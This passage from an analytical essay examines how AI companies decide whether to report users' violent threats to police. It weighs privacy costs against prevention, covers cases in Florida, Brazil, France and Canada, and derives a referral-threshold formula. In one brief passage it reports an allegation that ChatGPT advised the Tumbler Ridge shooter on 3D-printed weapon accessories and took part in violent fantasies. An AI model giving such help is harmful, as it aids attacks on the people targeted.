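Old warnings keep some value. The FBI's call-taker, for example, connected a new tip about Nikolas Cruz to one from months earlier. A searchable archive of company referrals could reveal similar connections, and it would work best if each report included the user's real name. Banks have to establish who their customers are, but an AI company may have only an email address and a payment card. Even a good archive would help only if the person came to police attention again before an attack.

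## What reporting costs the people reported

Most suspicious activity reports that banks file have no immediate effect on the customer, but an AI company's report of a violent threat can send police to the user's home the same day. Even if the police do nothing, a stranger at the company has already read the user's conversation.

Reporting harms people in four ways, and each harm affects different people. The worked example of a chatbot with 100 million users gives a rough idea of how many harmless people each would affect, if the police can investigate 500 reports and choose at random when they receive more.

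| Cost | Who bears it | What makes it grow | Harmless people affected, strict detector | Harmless people affected, loose detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read a private conversation | Flagged users, and anyone they wrote about | Flags that staff review | About 10,000 | About 100,000 |
| The police learn the user's name | Referred users | Referrals | About 200 | About 2,000 |
| The police investigate or detain someone without cause | Referred users and their families | Referrals, until the police reach capacity | About 200 | About 480 |
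| People keep quiet because they fear a report | Anyone who might confide in a chatbot | Publicity about reporting | Unknown | Unknown |

Staff read the conversations of about 50 harmless users for every one the company refers to the police. The intrusion is slight compared with an arrest, but a flagged conversation may describe an illness or a marriage, and the other people it mentions never agreed to the company's terms.

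The police may keep the names they receive. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties accused the Irish police of unlawfully keeping files on innocent people whom NCMEC had reported. A user who doesn't know about a report can't ask anyone to correct it, and none of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues studied promises to tell users after a referral.

Loosening the detector multiplies false referrals by ten but false investigations by only about 2.4, because the police run out of officers to investigate them. The smaller increase in investigations is not very reassuring, because the police would also find fewer of the people who really are planning violence.

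### The woman who used Claude as a diary

*Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) gives the police account of the Florida case. At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs allegedly told Claude that she was about to shoot up the sheriff's office. Just under 20 hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance and that she had got a new gun that day. After Anthropic reported her, officers arrested her at home without incident.

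She faces a charge of making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. County sheriff Carmine Marceno said she had admitted to using Claude like a "diary", according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026). The public account is based on the arrest report, and Anthropic had not confirmed the case when it became news, as *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (Tech Times UK, 2026) noted. Nobody seems to have reported a plea, a trial or a dismissal since.

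If the police account is accurate, the messages would meet even a strict standard for referral, because they named a target, an immediate time and a weapon. Anthropic's staff could not check whether the gun existed, and few people would want them to wait to find out. But someone venting to a chatbot at five in the morning could write the same words, and the woman apparently attacked nobody in the 20 hours after she said she was about to.

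The sheriff's office that received the case was also the alleged target. In 2022 it had arrested a 10-year-old boy under the same statute, over a message that Marceno considered an obvious threat. When WINK News (2023) asked Marceno what would happen if he was wrong, he replied, "I'm not going to be wrong going with what I feel." The boy's case was still in court nearly a year after the arrest. Even a company that sets a careful threshold for referral can't control when police make an arrest.

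Some Florida charges of this kind end without a conviction. A woman accused of threatening a health insurer apologised, and prosecutors then dropped the felony charge against her (LkldNow, *Charges have been dropped against Briana Boston*). Prosecutors also dropped all five counts against a man accused of threatening the state's governor and other officials (FOX 35 Orlando, *Charges dismissed against man accused of making social media threats*). Neither case began with a report from an AI company, but both people were arrested before prosecutors dropped the charges.

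### Whether words typed to a chatbot are a threat

Florida makes it an offence to send, post or transmit a threat to kill or hurt another person, or to commit a mass shooting, "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person", even if the person threatened never sees it (Florida Senate, *Written or electronic threats to kill, do bodily injury*).

Florida's law on written threats used to be narrower. In 2013 a Florida court held that a threat on Facebook counted as "sent" once the threatened person or a relative had viewed it, according to the law firm page *Written Threat to Kill or Do Bodily Injury*. A 2018 version of the law, which Florida's Third District Court of Appeal quoted in a later case, let prosecutors charge a mass shooting threat that anyone could view, but a threat to kill a particular person still had to go to that person or a relative. Legislators rewrote the offence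 in October 2021, according to Pumphrey Law Firm's *Written Threat Crimes*, and prosecutors can now charge either kind of threat if anyone could view it.

A prosecutor could argue that the woman transmitted her words to a company whose staff could, and did, read them. The defence could reply that she was addressing a machine. If an employee's ability to open the file is enough, a private diary kept in an online document might also be a felony, because staff at the company storing it could in principle read it too.

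Her state of mind also matters. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that the state must prove at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. The Florida Department of Law Enforcement has told officers about a Florida appeals court that declined to adopt its own standard but found the evidence in its case sufficient under *Counterman*. Someone who sincerely believes nobody will read her words can hardly be disregarding the risk that a reader will feel threatened, so the woman's remark about a diary may be her best defence.

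Companies that want to be open with users warn them that staff may read conversations, but the clearer the warning, the harder it becomes for a user to claim that she expected no reader. The warning is fair to people who notice it, but it also makes those who miss it easier to convict.

Florida's courts have upheld the statute because it punishes only threats, and they leave the judge or jury at trial to decide whether a particular post is a threat, according to a ruling reproduced in *Grigoriou Appendix* (2026). Courts developed that reasoning for social media, where posts have human readers. No court seems to have ruled on words typed only to a chatbot.

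Cheon and colleagues propose a separate judicial review that would help in such a case. They borrow the idea from a federal rule that restricts the use of addiction treatment records against patients. The judge could ask whether the referral was justified and whether the user had done anything beyond writing. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of another crime under the ordinary rules. In the Florida case, much would depend on whether the woman had really bought a gun.

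### 54 days in custody in Brazil

In Brazil, a 36-year-old farmer exchanged messages with ChatGPT for almost two months about what the police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. BBC News Mundo's *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026) quotes one message in which the farmer claimed to have offered another man 50,000 to kill him and his son. He wrote that the man had refused because one of the victims would be a child. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. State police arrested the farmer on 19 June 2026, three days after receiving the case, because they believed he planned to kill his son before the 20th.

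Officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope on his property. Brenno Andrade, who heads the state's cybercrime police, says this corroborated everything OpenAI had supplied. That seems too strong. The rope fits the police's suspicion that he was suicidal, but the bottles prove little until a laboratory identifies their contents. Investigators were still examining his phone to find out whether he had contacted a hired killer. Such contact would be much better evidence of a plan.

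The farmer spent 54 days in custody. He was released on 13 August because of delays in the investigation, and as of September he had not been charged. He has to accept electronic monitoring and may not contact his son or the boy's mother. Brazilian law normally treats a crime as committed only once someone has begun to carry it out, and his lawyer, Pedro Paulo Pessi, says the farmer only talked nonsense to a chatbot.

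According to Rijo, the defence complains that OpenAI handed over the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The police agree that this happened, and Andrade confirms it in InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the BBC's report. Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, argues that investigators need the whole conversation to see whether the chatbot reacted to what the farmer wrote or steered him. For example, if a chatbot had asked a user how he would carry out an attack, his answer would look less like a plan he had volunteered.

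OpenAI did not tell the BBC why it had left out the replies. Protecting the user's privacy would be a poor reason, since his own messages were the sensitive part. The company also has its own interest in what its chatbot writes. In April, Florida authorities opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT had contributed to a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI denies that it did. There is no evidence that concern about blame influenced the Brazilian referral, but a company that might share the blame for a conversation should not choose which side of it the police see.

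Still, the referral may have saved a child's life. Even Fernandes, who fears that police will open investigations based only on an AI's interpretation of someone's words, thinks the identifiable victim helps explain OpenAI's decision. The police and courts, rather than OpenAI, were responsible for the length of the detention.

### Two other outcomes

Being reported can have consequences for a person that continue after the criminal case ends. According to Particle News, a man in Strasbourg asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. The FBI alerted the French police, and an elite unit arrested him on 3 April 2026. Officers found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems and was hospitalised against his will after his release from custody.

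OpenAI also reported a Florida man who had described waiting outside his ex-girlfriend's gym to shoot her. He told ChatGPT that he had bought three guns, sent her photographs of them and repeatedly called and texted her, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. He lost his job at an investment bank after his arrest. He later pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking and written threats, in a deal that kept him out of prison.

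According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), it is plausible that reporting the user prevented harm. That seems right, though nobody can know whether he would have attacked the woman he wrote about. His conviction doesn't settle whether words typed only to a chatbot are a crime, because he had also harassed her directly.

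| Person reported | Evidence beyond the conversation | Legal result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Woman in Florida | None made public, apart from her alleged remark about a diary | Charged, no known verdict |
| Farmer in Brazil | Bottles and a rope, with tests unfinished | 54 days in custody, no charge |
| Man in Strasbourg | No weapon found | Case dropped |
| Man in Florida | Photographs of guns, and harassment of the victim | Guilty plea, no prison |

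Only the last of these four people is known to be guilty of a crime. The four are a poor sample of the people companies report, because journalists hear about arrests far more often than about visits that lead to no further action.

### The father whom Google reported

The best-known wrongful report, which Kashmir Hill described in The New York Times in August 2022, involved photographs rather than a conversation. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. His phone copied the pictures to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible child abuse. The images were new, so the software had to judge what they showed.

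Google closed the father's account and reported him. The San Francisco police obtained warrants for the contents of the account, including his searches, location history and messages, and an investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to restore the account. He had lost years of email and photographs, and his phone number too, because Google was his mobile provider. The investigator had been unable to reach him by phone or email to tell him he had been cleared.

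Human review did not prevent the mistake. Google said its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the pictures. They did not know about the nurse's request, which explained the pictures, but they could have learned of it by asking the user.

Google has since improved its appeals process. In 2023 Hill reported that a new process had restored the account of a mother whose son had uploaded a video of himself dancing naked. Restoring an account doesn't undo any disclosure already made to the police.

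At least one AI company, Anthropic, now uses the same type of software. Parents who would once have sent a doctor a picture of a rash may now show it to a chatbot first, so the same mistake could easily happen again.

### Whether fear of a report keeps people quiet

Nobody seems to have measured whether people tell chatbots less once they know the company may call the police. Cheon and colleagues leave that question to future surveys. Their evidence comes mostly from studies of government surveillance after Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013.

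Jonathon Penney found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the measure. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a much smaller fall, of about two percentage points, in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. Neither study was a randomised experiment, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. Looking up a bomb out of curiosity is easier to give up than confiding in someone, so the effect on confessions could be smaller.

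In a 1997 experiment on medical confidentiality, Carol Ford and colleagues played 562 teenagers a recording of a doctor's appointment and randomly varied what the doctor promised. The share who said they would return was 53% when the doctor didn't mention confidentiality, 62% when the doctor promised it with stated exceptions, and 72% when the promise was unconditional. The teenagers were only imagining an appointment, however, so their answers may not match what they would do at a real one.

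In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people talked to a virtual interviewer. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things about themselves than those who believed a person did. If chatbot users react the same way, the human reviewers who protect them from false reports may also make them less candid. The experiment involved no threat of a police report, so it can't show how large that effect would be.

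The economist Griffin Edwards studied state laws that require therapists to act when a patient threatens someone, and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. Dangerous patients may have stopped confiding in therapists, or therapists may have avoided treating them. But Edwards could not observe what happened in therapy, and states that adopted such laws may have changed in other ways at the same time.

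Cheon and colleagues cite research in which patients hid suicidal thoughts from clinicians because they feared coercive treatment. This supports OpenAI's decision not to refer self-harm cases to the police, but the evidence comes from patients' own explanations and does not show how large the effect is.

Even a small deterrent effect could cancel the benefit of a looser threshold. In the worked example, loosening the detector raises the number of true reports from 72 to 76. If news of the change led six of the 100 people planning violence to stop writing about it, the company would send only about 71 true reports. Some people are evidently not deterred, since the woman in Florida and the farmer in Brazil both wrote their messages months after the Tumbler Ridge case made headlines.

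### Privacy and the people at risk

The best argument for privacy begins with the principle that the law does not punish thoughts. People use chatbots to work through anger and fantasies that they will never act on, and the chatbot encourages them to continue. Cheon and colleagues therefore say the company must justify reporting, since it has far more information and power than the user and chooses to send the conversation somewhere the user did not intend. A wrongly reported person is also certain to be harmed, while the attack that a report might prevent is usually speculative.

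The people whom users threaten have interests too. The farmer's son was eight. He could not protect himself and had no say in how much risk he should bear for the sake of his father's privacy. Patricia Peck, a Brazilian specialist in digital law, argues that a company has an ethical and sometimes a legal duty to act once there is a particular victim, the means to carry out the attack and an immediate risk.

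Defenders of reporting can also argue that it exposes few people. OpenAI makes about 200 referrals a quarter, or about 800 a year, and around a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by mid-2025. Even if every referral concerned a different person, fewer than one user in 500,000 would be referred each year.

The low number of referrals is a good reason to doubt that police will investigate ordinary users in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about the other harms, because OpenAI has not published how many conversations its staff read or how many of the referred users were harmless. It also doesn't reassure people who have heard about an arrest and can't tell which words led to it.

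Protecting potential victims justifies reporting someone who writes what the farmer is said to have written, but it doesn't justify withholding the chatbot's replies from investigators, or leaving a harmless person unaware that the police have a file on them long after any danger has passed. Companies and police could end both practices without missing any attacks.

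## How to set an escalation threshold

Reviewers deciding whether to refer a flagged user weigh an attack that the police might prevent against the harm to the user if he is harmless and the police time the report will take. A short formula combines all three into a threshold.

### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the chance that a report is true, *B* the benefit if the police act on a true report, and *c* the harm to a person wrongly reported. Let *h* be the hours it takes to assess the report and *s* the value of an hour of an investigator's time. On average, a referral brings a benefit of *pB*, does harm of (1 − *p*)*c* and uses time worth *sh*. The company should refer the case if the benefit exceeds the two costs:

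*pB* > (1 − *p*)*c* + *sh*

Rearranging gives the threshold:

*p* > (*c* + *sh*) / (*B* + *c*)

Suppose that *B* is 1,000, *c* is 5 and *h* is 4. The units are arbitrary, but with these values one true report offsets 200 wrongful ones. If investigators have time to spare, *s* might be 1, and the threshold is 9 / 1,005, or 0.9%. If a full queue raises *s* to 20, the threshold is 85 / 1,005, or 8.5%. A conversation with a 3% chance of being a real threat is therefore worth referring to an agency with time to spare but not to an overloaded one.

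| Assumptions | Threshold if *s* = 1 | Threshold if *s* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| *B* = 1,000, *c* = 5, *h* = 4 | 0.9% | 8.5% |
| A wrongful report does ten times the harm (*c* = 50) | 5.1% | 12.4% |
| Assessment takes one hour (*h* = 1) | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| A true report is worth ten times as much (*B* = 10,000) | 0.09% | 0.85% |

The value of an hour, *s*, is the value of whatever the investigator would otherwise have done with it, not the investigator's wage. An investigator with nothing urgent to do gives up little by reading one more report. When the queue is full, each new report displaces another, and *s* depends on what the displaced report would have been worth. A displaced report with an 8.5% chance of being true would have been worth 80 units before counting the investigator's time, or 20 an hour over four hours. Setting *s* at 20 therefore means assuming that each new report displaces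 one like this. If the two reports have the same stakes and take equally long, the company should send the new one only if it is more likely to be true than the one it displaces.

This matters after a terrible attack, when people put a higher value on preventing the next one. Higher stakes are a good reason to hire more investigators, but not to send weaker reports to investigators who are already fully occupied with similar threats. The last row of the table, which holds *s* fixed, shows a threshold of 0.85% for a busy agency after a tenfold rise in *B*. But if the displaced reports also concern possible attacks, their value has risen tenfold too, so *s* goes up to about 210 and the threshold returns to 8.5%.

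### The marginal report

A company deciding whether to lower its threshold should apply the formula only to the reports that the change would add, because the others would reach the police anyway. In the worked example, reports under the loose detector were 3.7% likely to be true on average, well above the 0.9% threshold for a quiet agency, but the added reports were only 0.2% likely to be true.

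With *s* at 1 and enough officers to investigate everything, the strict setting is worth about 69,900 units and the loose one about 57,700, so loosening the threshold loses about 12,200 units. A company that looked only at its average would miss this loss because the loose setting's total value is still positive.

If *B* were above roughly 4,000, loosening the detector would be worthwhile for an agency with time to spare. A *B* of 1,000 may well be too low. It means that when *s* is 1, police action on a true report is worth 1,000 hours of an investigator's time, or about half a year's work. Preventing a murder is surely worth more than that. But many people who plan violence never carry it out, and the police cannot stop everyone who tries, so acting on a true report is worth much less than preventing a murder for certain.

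### What the company does not know

Nobody has a good way to measure *B* or *c*. The harm to a wrongly reported person could be a short conversation on the doorstep or 54 days in custody, as it was for the Brazilian farmer if he was harmless. People who disagree about these values will reach different thresholds from the same evidence, and better software won't resolve that disagreement.

A company can in principle measure the chance that a report is true, but this is slow when true cases are rare. Reviewers' estimates are calibrated if, for example, about one in a hundred of the cases they put at 1% prove true. To check whether cases near the 0.9% threshold really have that chance, give or take half, a company would need about 16 true cases, and therefore the outcomes of about 1,800 cases near the threshold. At OpenAI's current rate of referral, that would take about two years, even if every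 referral were a borderline case and the police reported every outcome.

The company also cannot see *s*, which varies between police forces and from night to night. Since it bears neither *s* nor *c*, it has much the same incentive as a bank to set its threshold too low.

The formula has too many unknowns to produce an exact threshold, but a company can use it to identify the assumptions behind a proposed threshold. For example, a politician who wants companies to report cases with a 0.2% chance of being true must believe either that preventing an attack justifies hundreds of wrongful investigations or that the police have plenty of spare time.

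### The flooding argument

Critics of low thresholds fear that weak reports will swamp the police. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A lower threshold adds mostly false reports.
2. The police can investigate only a fixed number of reports.
3. They cannot cheaply separate the strong reports from the weak ones.
4. Real cases therefore wait longer, or nobody investigates them.

A lower threshold probably adds mostly false reports, but that alone is a poor reason to reject it. Even for the busy agency in the example, a report with a 90% chance of being false is worth sending. The strength of the added reports also depends on which threshold the company lowers. Loosening the detector adds conversations that nobody thought suspicious before, while relaxing the final standard for referral adds cases that trained staff have already examined and found worrying, as with the Tumbler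 Ridge account. Those cases should be much stronger, though no company has published figures that would confirm this.

Triage capacity isn't entirely fixed, because governments can hire more investigators, although recruits need training. In the worked example, about 14 full-time investigators would need three months to assess the 1,804 added reports, and they would find four more dangerous people. Many governments would gladly pay 14 salaries for that, but the money wouldn't undo the harm to the roughly 1,800 harmless people who were also reported.

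Another, simpler objection is that the volumes are small. OpenAI makes a little over 200 police referrals a quarter. At four hours each, they would take about 800 hours, less than the working time of two investigators, spread across every country involved. Even at 40 hours each, they would need about 15 investigators worldwide. If all of them went to the FBI's national tip line, they would add about one report for every 1,700 it received in 2017.

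These figures show that violence referrals are not flooding the police today, but they could in the future. OpenAI already sends about 63,000 child exploitation reports a quarter, and violence referrals could grow quickly if companies loosened their detectors or stopped reviewing cases. A small rural force might also struggle with a single urgent report at night.

As for sorting, it would be cheap if companies marked their weak reports as weak, though fear of blame discourages them from doing so.

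Even if all three premises hold, real cases may not suffer. A report waiting in a queue is still more likely to reach an officer than one the company never sends. An officer who receives a threat of a shooting may postpone work on a burglary rather than on another threat, which keeps *s* low. This is less likely in a specialised unit such as an Internet Crimes Against Children task force, where a weak report mostly displaces other reports of child abuse. The flooding argument is therefore much more convincing for those units than for general police forces.

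### The context argument

Supporters of lower thresholds reply that a company sees only part of the evidence. Their argument also has three premises:

1. The police have information about a user that the company lacks.
2. This information can turn a weak suspicion into a strong one.
3. Officers who receive a referral will look for the information and can act on it.
4. A company that waits for strong evidence will therefore withhold some reports that would have been decisive.

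OpenAI accepts at least the starting point. In its October post, which Rijo quotes, it says that the police, families and others have "critical authority, context and real-world reach".

The formula gives a rough estimate of how much this context lowers the threshold. The estimate assumes that an officer spends six minutes checking police records and investigates only if the user has a record of violence. As in the earlier example, half of the dangerous users have such a record, compared with 5% of the harmless ones. The harm is 1 for each harmless person whose name reaches the police, plus a further 5 for each one they investigate. With *s* at 20, the threshold falls from 8.5% to about 1.6%.

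A quick check therefore justifies a much lower threshold, even for a busy agency. But that threshold, 1.6%, is still about seven times the chance that an added report in the worked example is true. The check also leads officers to set aside reports about the half of dangerous users who have no record.

The context argument may have no natural limit, since police files could in principle make almost any remark look significant. Michael Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, warns that making AI companies liable for failing to report private conversations creates its own risks. Checking those files would also make people whom the police have visited during a mental health crisis more likely than other users to be investigated for the same words.

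### What the police knew before Tumbler Ridge

Police already knew a good deal about Jesse Van Rootselaar when OpenAI banned her account in June 2025. Officers had visited her home several times over concerns about her mental health and had apprehended her more than once for assessment under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). They had also seized guns from the home and returned them after a successful court petition. National Post's *What we have learned about the warning signs* (2026) puts the most recent visit in spring 2025, at most a few months before the ban.

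Some of the evidence was public. In 2021 her mother invited Facebook friends to follow a YouTube channel where her child posted about hunting and guns. An interest in guns is common and usually harmless, but an officer who already had the police file and a warning from OpenAI might have taken it more seriously.

Canadian police also had the power to act under section 117.04 of the Criminal Code, which lets them seize a person's guns, in some cases without a warrant, if they have reasonable grounds to believe the person is a danger to anyone. A judge then reviews the seizure and can ban the person from having guns for up to five years.

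This supports the claim that the police held important context, but it is less clear that a referral would have changed how they used it. They already knew about the mental health crises and the guns, and the guns still went back to the house. Chad Zummack, a retired RCMP officer who specialised in firearms cases, told CKPG Today's *A warning unheeded* (2026) that poor handling of seizures and court deadlines could have led to the return of guns that police should have kept. He described this only as a possible cause.

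Keeping those guns might not have been enough either. Police say they had never seized the shotgun they believe she used at home or the main gun she used at the school. In February they did not know where the school gun came from. A visit in June 2025 could have found these guns only if she already had access to them.

Suppose OpenAI's reviewers had put the chance of an attack at 0.5%, and the user's police record multiplied the odds by ten. The chance would have risen to 4.8%. That is well above the 0.9% threshold for a quiet agency but below the 8.5% threshold for an overloaded one, so the right decision would still have depended on how busy the officers were.

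David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that OpenAI had had an opportunity to alert the authorities and potentially prevent the killings, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic. It is uncertain whether a warning would have prevented them. Court documents show that the RCMP learned of the two ChatGPT accounts from the FBI on 15 February, five days after the attack, as CTV News' *Unsealed Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (2026) reports. Much of the text in those documents is blacked out, but a coming coroner's inquest may show what local officers would have done with an earlier warning.

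### Imminence, targets and preparation

Companies can't measure *p* precisely, so they describe their thresholds in words. The usual tests are whether an attack is imminent, whether it has an identifiable target and whether the user has prepared for it. Each test is a rough guide to a different part of the formula.

Imminence matters mainly because it affects how risky it is to wait. If an attack is months away, a company can watch for better evidence before it reports anyone, but if the attack is tonight, a delayed referral may be useless. The company can also wait for evidence only while it can still see what the user writes. After OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, it could no longer do so, and it missed her second account. A strict imminence test is therefore hardest to defend when a company is about to ban a user. The company should decide at that point whether the case is strong enough to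 refer, since it may not get another chance.

Cheon and colleagues would normally handle less urgent cases through warnings, account restrictions and advice about counselling. They concede that a user with a serious plan can continue it elsewhere, so they make an exception for concrete preparations.

A true report is more useful when the target is identifiable, because the police can warn or guard someone and can sometimes investigate faster. Cheon and colleagues would count a place or a group as well as a person, so a named school would be enough. Of the three sets of American rules they studied, only California's requires an identifiable or foreseeable victim. Requiring an identifiable target would exclude someone who has decided to kill but hasn't yet chosen where.

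Preparation, such as buying a rifle or scouting a building, is the best evidence that a threat is real, since few people would do these things as a joke. But a chatbot company usually sees only the user's claim to have prepared. For example, the man who told Claude that he had bought a semi-automatic rifle later said he was joking.

| Case | Imminent? | Identifiable target? | Stated preparation? |
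|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge account, June 2025 | Reviewers found no imminent plan | None reported | None reported |
| Florida woman, September 2026 | Yes | A sheriff's office | A new gun |
| Brazilian farmer, June 2026 | Yes, according to the police | His son | An offer to a hired killer |
| Explosives threat to Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes | Anthropic's office | None reported |
| Rifle message about Dario Amodei, August 2026 | Unclear | Amodei | A rifle |

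Of these users, only the one who met none of the tests is known to have killed anyone. Five cases can't show how well the tests work in general, but they show that a user's explicitness is a poor measure of how dangerous they are.

A preparation test might have worked on the killer's later chats. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, November 2026) describes a media report newly alleging that, in the months before the attack, ChatGPT advised her on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and took part in graphic violent fantasies. If this is accurate, the later chats may have contained the kind of concrete preparation that is missing from published accounts of the June conversations. OpenAI would still have had to notice the chats, and a reviewer would have had to judge that she intended an attack.

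### Points scores

A company could instead assign points to each warning sign and refer users whose total is high enough. OpenAI's unpublished "structured criteria" might work something like this.

A points score can follow Bayes' theorem. Start with a flagged conversation that has a 0.9% chance of being a real threat, as under the strict detector in the worked example. Suppose that a named target is three times as common among real threats as among false ones, and a claim to own a weapon five times as common. If the two signs are independent, together they multiply the odds by 15, and the chance rises to 12%. That passes the 8.5% threshold for a busy agency, while a named target alone, at 2.6%, does not. (Software can add the logarithms of these numbers, which is why the result looks like a total of points.)

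This lets several weak signs make up for the lack of a date or a target. It also lets harmless explanations, such as a long history of writing crime novels, count against a referral.

A score can overstate the risk by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose that a stated date multiplies the odds by four and a named target multiplies them by three. If the score treats the two as independent, it multiplies the odds by 12, and the chance comes to about 10%. But if users who name a date almost always name a target as well, the target adds little information, and the true chance is closer to 3.5%. The company would then send a busy agency a case that belongs well below the threshold.

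Users also find a score harder to predict than a test written in words, and a company that published the exact points would help a careful attacker stay below the limit. Cheon and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise, in which companies publish the facts that decide a referral but not how their detection software works. A company could then use a score to rank the cases that meet the published test, and tell the police each case's rank.

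### Different harms need different thresholds

A single threshold for every kind of misuse would make little sense, because the terms of the formula vary so much from one kind to another. With child abuse images, *p* can be close to 100%, because a trained reviewer can often establish what a file shows. It can be much lower for new images whose context the reviewer doesn't know, as with the father whom Google reported. A child in a new image may still be in danger long after the upload, so an imminence test would exclude many valuable reports, and American law rightly has no such test for this material.

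Threats of violence are harder to verify than matches with known images, and reports of them quickly become less useful. Escalating a threat requires a higher standard of evidence, a faster decision, and a reviewer who has read the whole conversation.

For biological weapons, *B* could be enormous. If it is 100,000 and a specialist needs 40 hours to assess a report, the threshold for an agency with time to spare is 0.045%, or about one case in 2,200. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small from conversations. To check such estimates by the method described earlier, a company would need the outcomes of about 35,000 cases. With a large enough *B*, the formula would justify reporting almost any student who asked about a dangerous virus. A company should therefore require some evidence of intent or preparation, however large the possible harm. The threat need not be imminent, since making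 a weapon could take months and the police would want to know early.

The company can also prevent some of this harm by having the chatbot refuse to help. A refusal hinders a would-be poisoner who needs technical help, but not a man with a rifle who doesn't need the chatbot. *B* should count only what a referral adds to a refusal, which may still be a lot if the user can turn to another model.

Cyber misuse ranges from petty fraud to an attack on a hospital's computers. Cheon and colleagues would rule out referrals where only property is at risk, and the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act would not cover them either. An attack that could shut down an intensive care unit would qualify under both standards. Most password thefts would not, so a company would need another legal basis to report them.

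## Who should filter reports before police see them

When a conversation is flagged for threats of violence, the company's own reviewers decide whether it meets the escalation threshold. However, they know little about the user, and their employer bears almost none of the burden of a needless investigation. Governments could give this job to somebody else, or add another filter between the company and the police.

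### Five arrangements

Under direct reporting, the last arrangement in the table, the company forwards whatever its software flags and leaves all the sorting to officers.

| Arrangement | Who filters | Who sees the conversations | Who pays for the filtering | Who answers for mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | Company reviewers | The company, and the police in referred cases | The company | The company, mainly through bad publicity and lawsuits |
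| Company with outside experts | Company reviewers, with advice | The experts as well | The company, unless a government appoints the experts | Still the company, unless the experts have the last word |
| Clearinghouse for threats of violence | Company reviewers, then specialist analysts | The clearinghouse as well | Government, industry or both | The clearinghouse, if the law lets it discard reports |
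| Public body that passes on a selection | Company reviewers with a low threshold, then officials | Officials as well, in many harmless cases | Taxpayers | The body and the minister responsible for it |
| Direct reporting to police | Police officers | The police, in every flagged case | Police budgets | The police |

Direct reporting is the easiest option to rule out. With the strict detector in the worked example, the police would get about 10,000 unreviewed flags instead of 272 reviewed reports, and would learn the names of 50 times as many harmless people.

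When a company filters reports alone, the fewest people see each conversation, and the company can act quickly if it has enough reviewers. But it isn't accountable to anyone in particular. According to Giansante's *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, British Columbia premier David Eby considers it unacceptable for companies to decide on their own whether to report.

According to O'Leary, outside specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement have helped OpenAI refine its criteria. They may be better than ordinary reviewers at telling a fantasy from a plan, but they don't have any police file on the user either. Canada's AI minister reportedly discussed going further with Sam Altman, by having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and judge whether to notify the police. If the government chose those experts, the state might be reading private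 conversations before anyone had decided to report them.

Nobody seems to run a clearinghouse for threats typed to chatbots. A clearinghouse could detect that a user banned by OpenAI was making the same threats to Claude, which neither company can see by itself. To filter reports, it would need the power to discard weak ones, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) lacks. In the United States it would probably also need a new law, because the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act covers disclosure to "a governmental entity", and Congress wrote a separate exception for NCMEC.

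Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees. If each report takes four hours, OpenAI's current referrals would keep that person busy for about nine hours a day. An emergency service needs the spare time, but nine hours of work a day hardly justifies a new institution. For now, a small desk inside an existing police agency would do the same work.

### The Dutch split between "unusual" and "suspicious"

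Banking has the best examples of public bodies that receive broad reports and pass on only some of them. Most countries have a financial intelligence unit (FIU), which receives reports of possible money laundering. In the Netherlands, banks and other businesses report "unusual" transactions to the FIU, whose analysts decide which are "suspicious", and only those go to investigators. Under European rules due in July 2027, every reported transaction will be called "suspicious", but the unit will still decide which ones to pass on.

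A transaction can count as unusual for two reasons. It may exceed a fixed limit, such as €15,000 for a credit card payment, or the business may suspect a crime. In 2025 the unit received reports of over 3 million unusual transactions and declared 92,043 suspicious, according to FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026). That is about 3%, a little less than in 2024. (The rate is approximate because the unit may declare a transaction suspicious in a later year than the one in which it received the report.)

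Reports triggered by fixed limits made up 60% of the total but only about 13% of the transactions that the Dutch unit declared suspicious. A report based on a person's suspicion was about ten times as likely to reach investigators, at 6.7% against 0.7%. This is an argument against AI companies automatically referring users who type certain words. The unit finds the automatic reports useful later, to fill in the finances of people it is already analysing, but a report of a threat of violence seldom stays useful that long.

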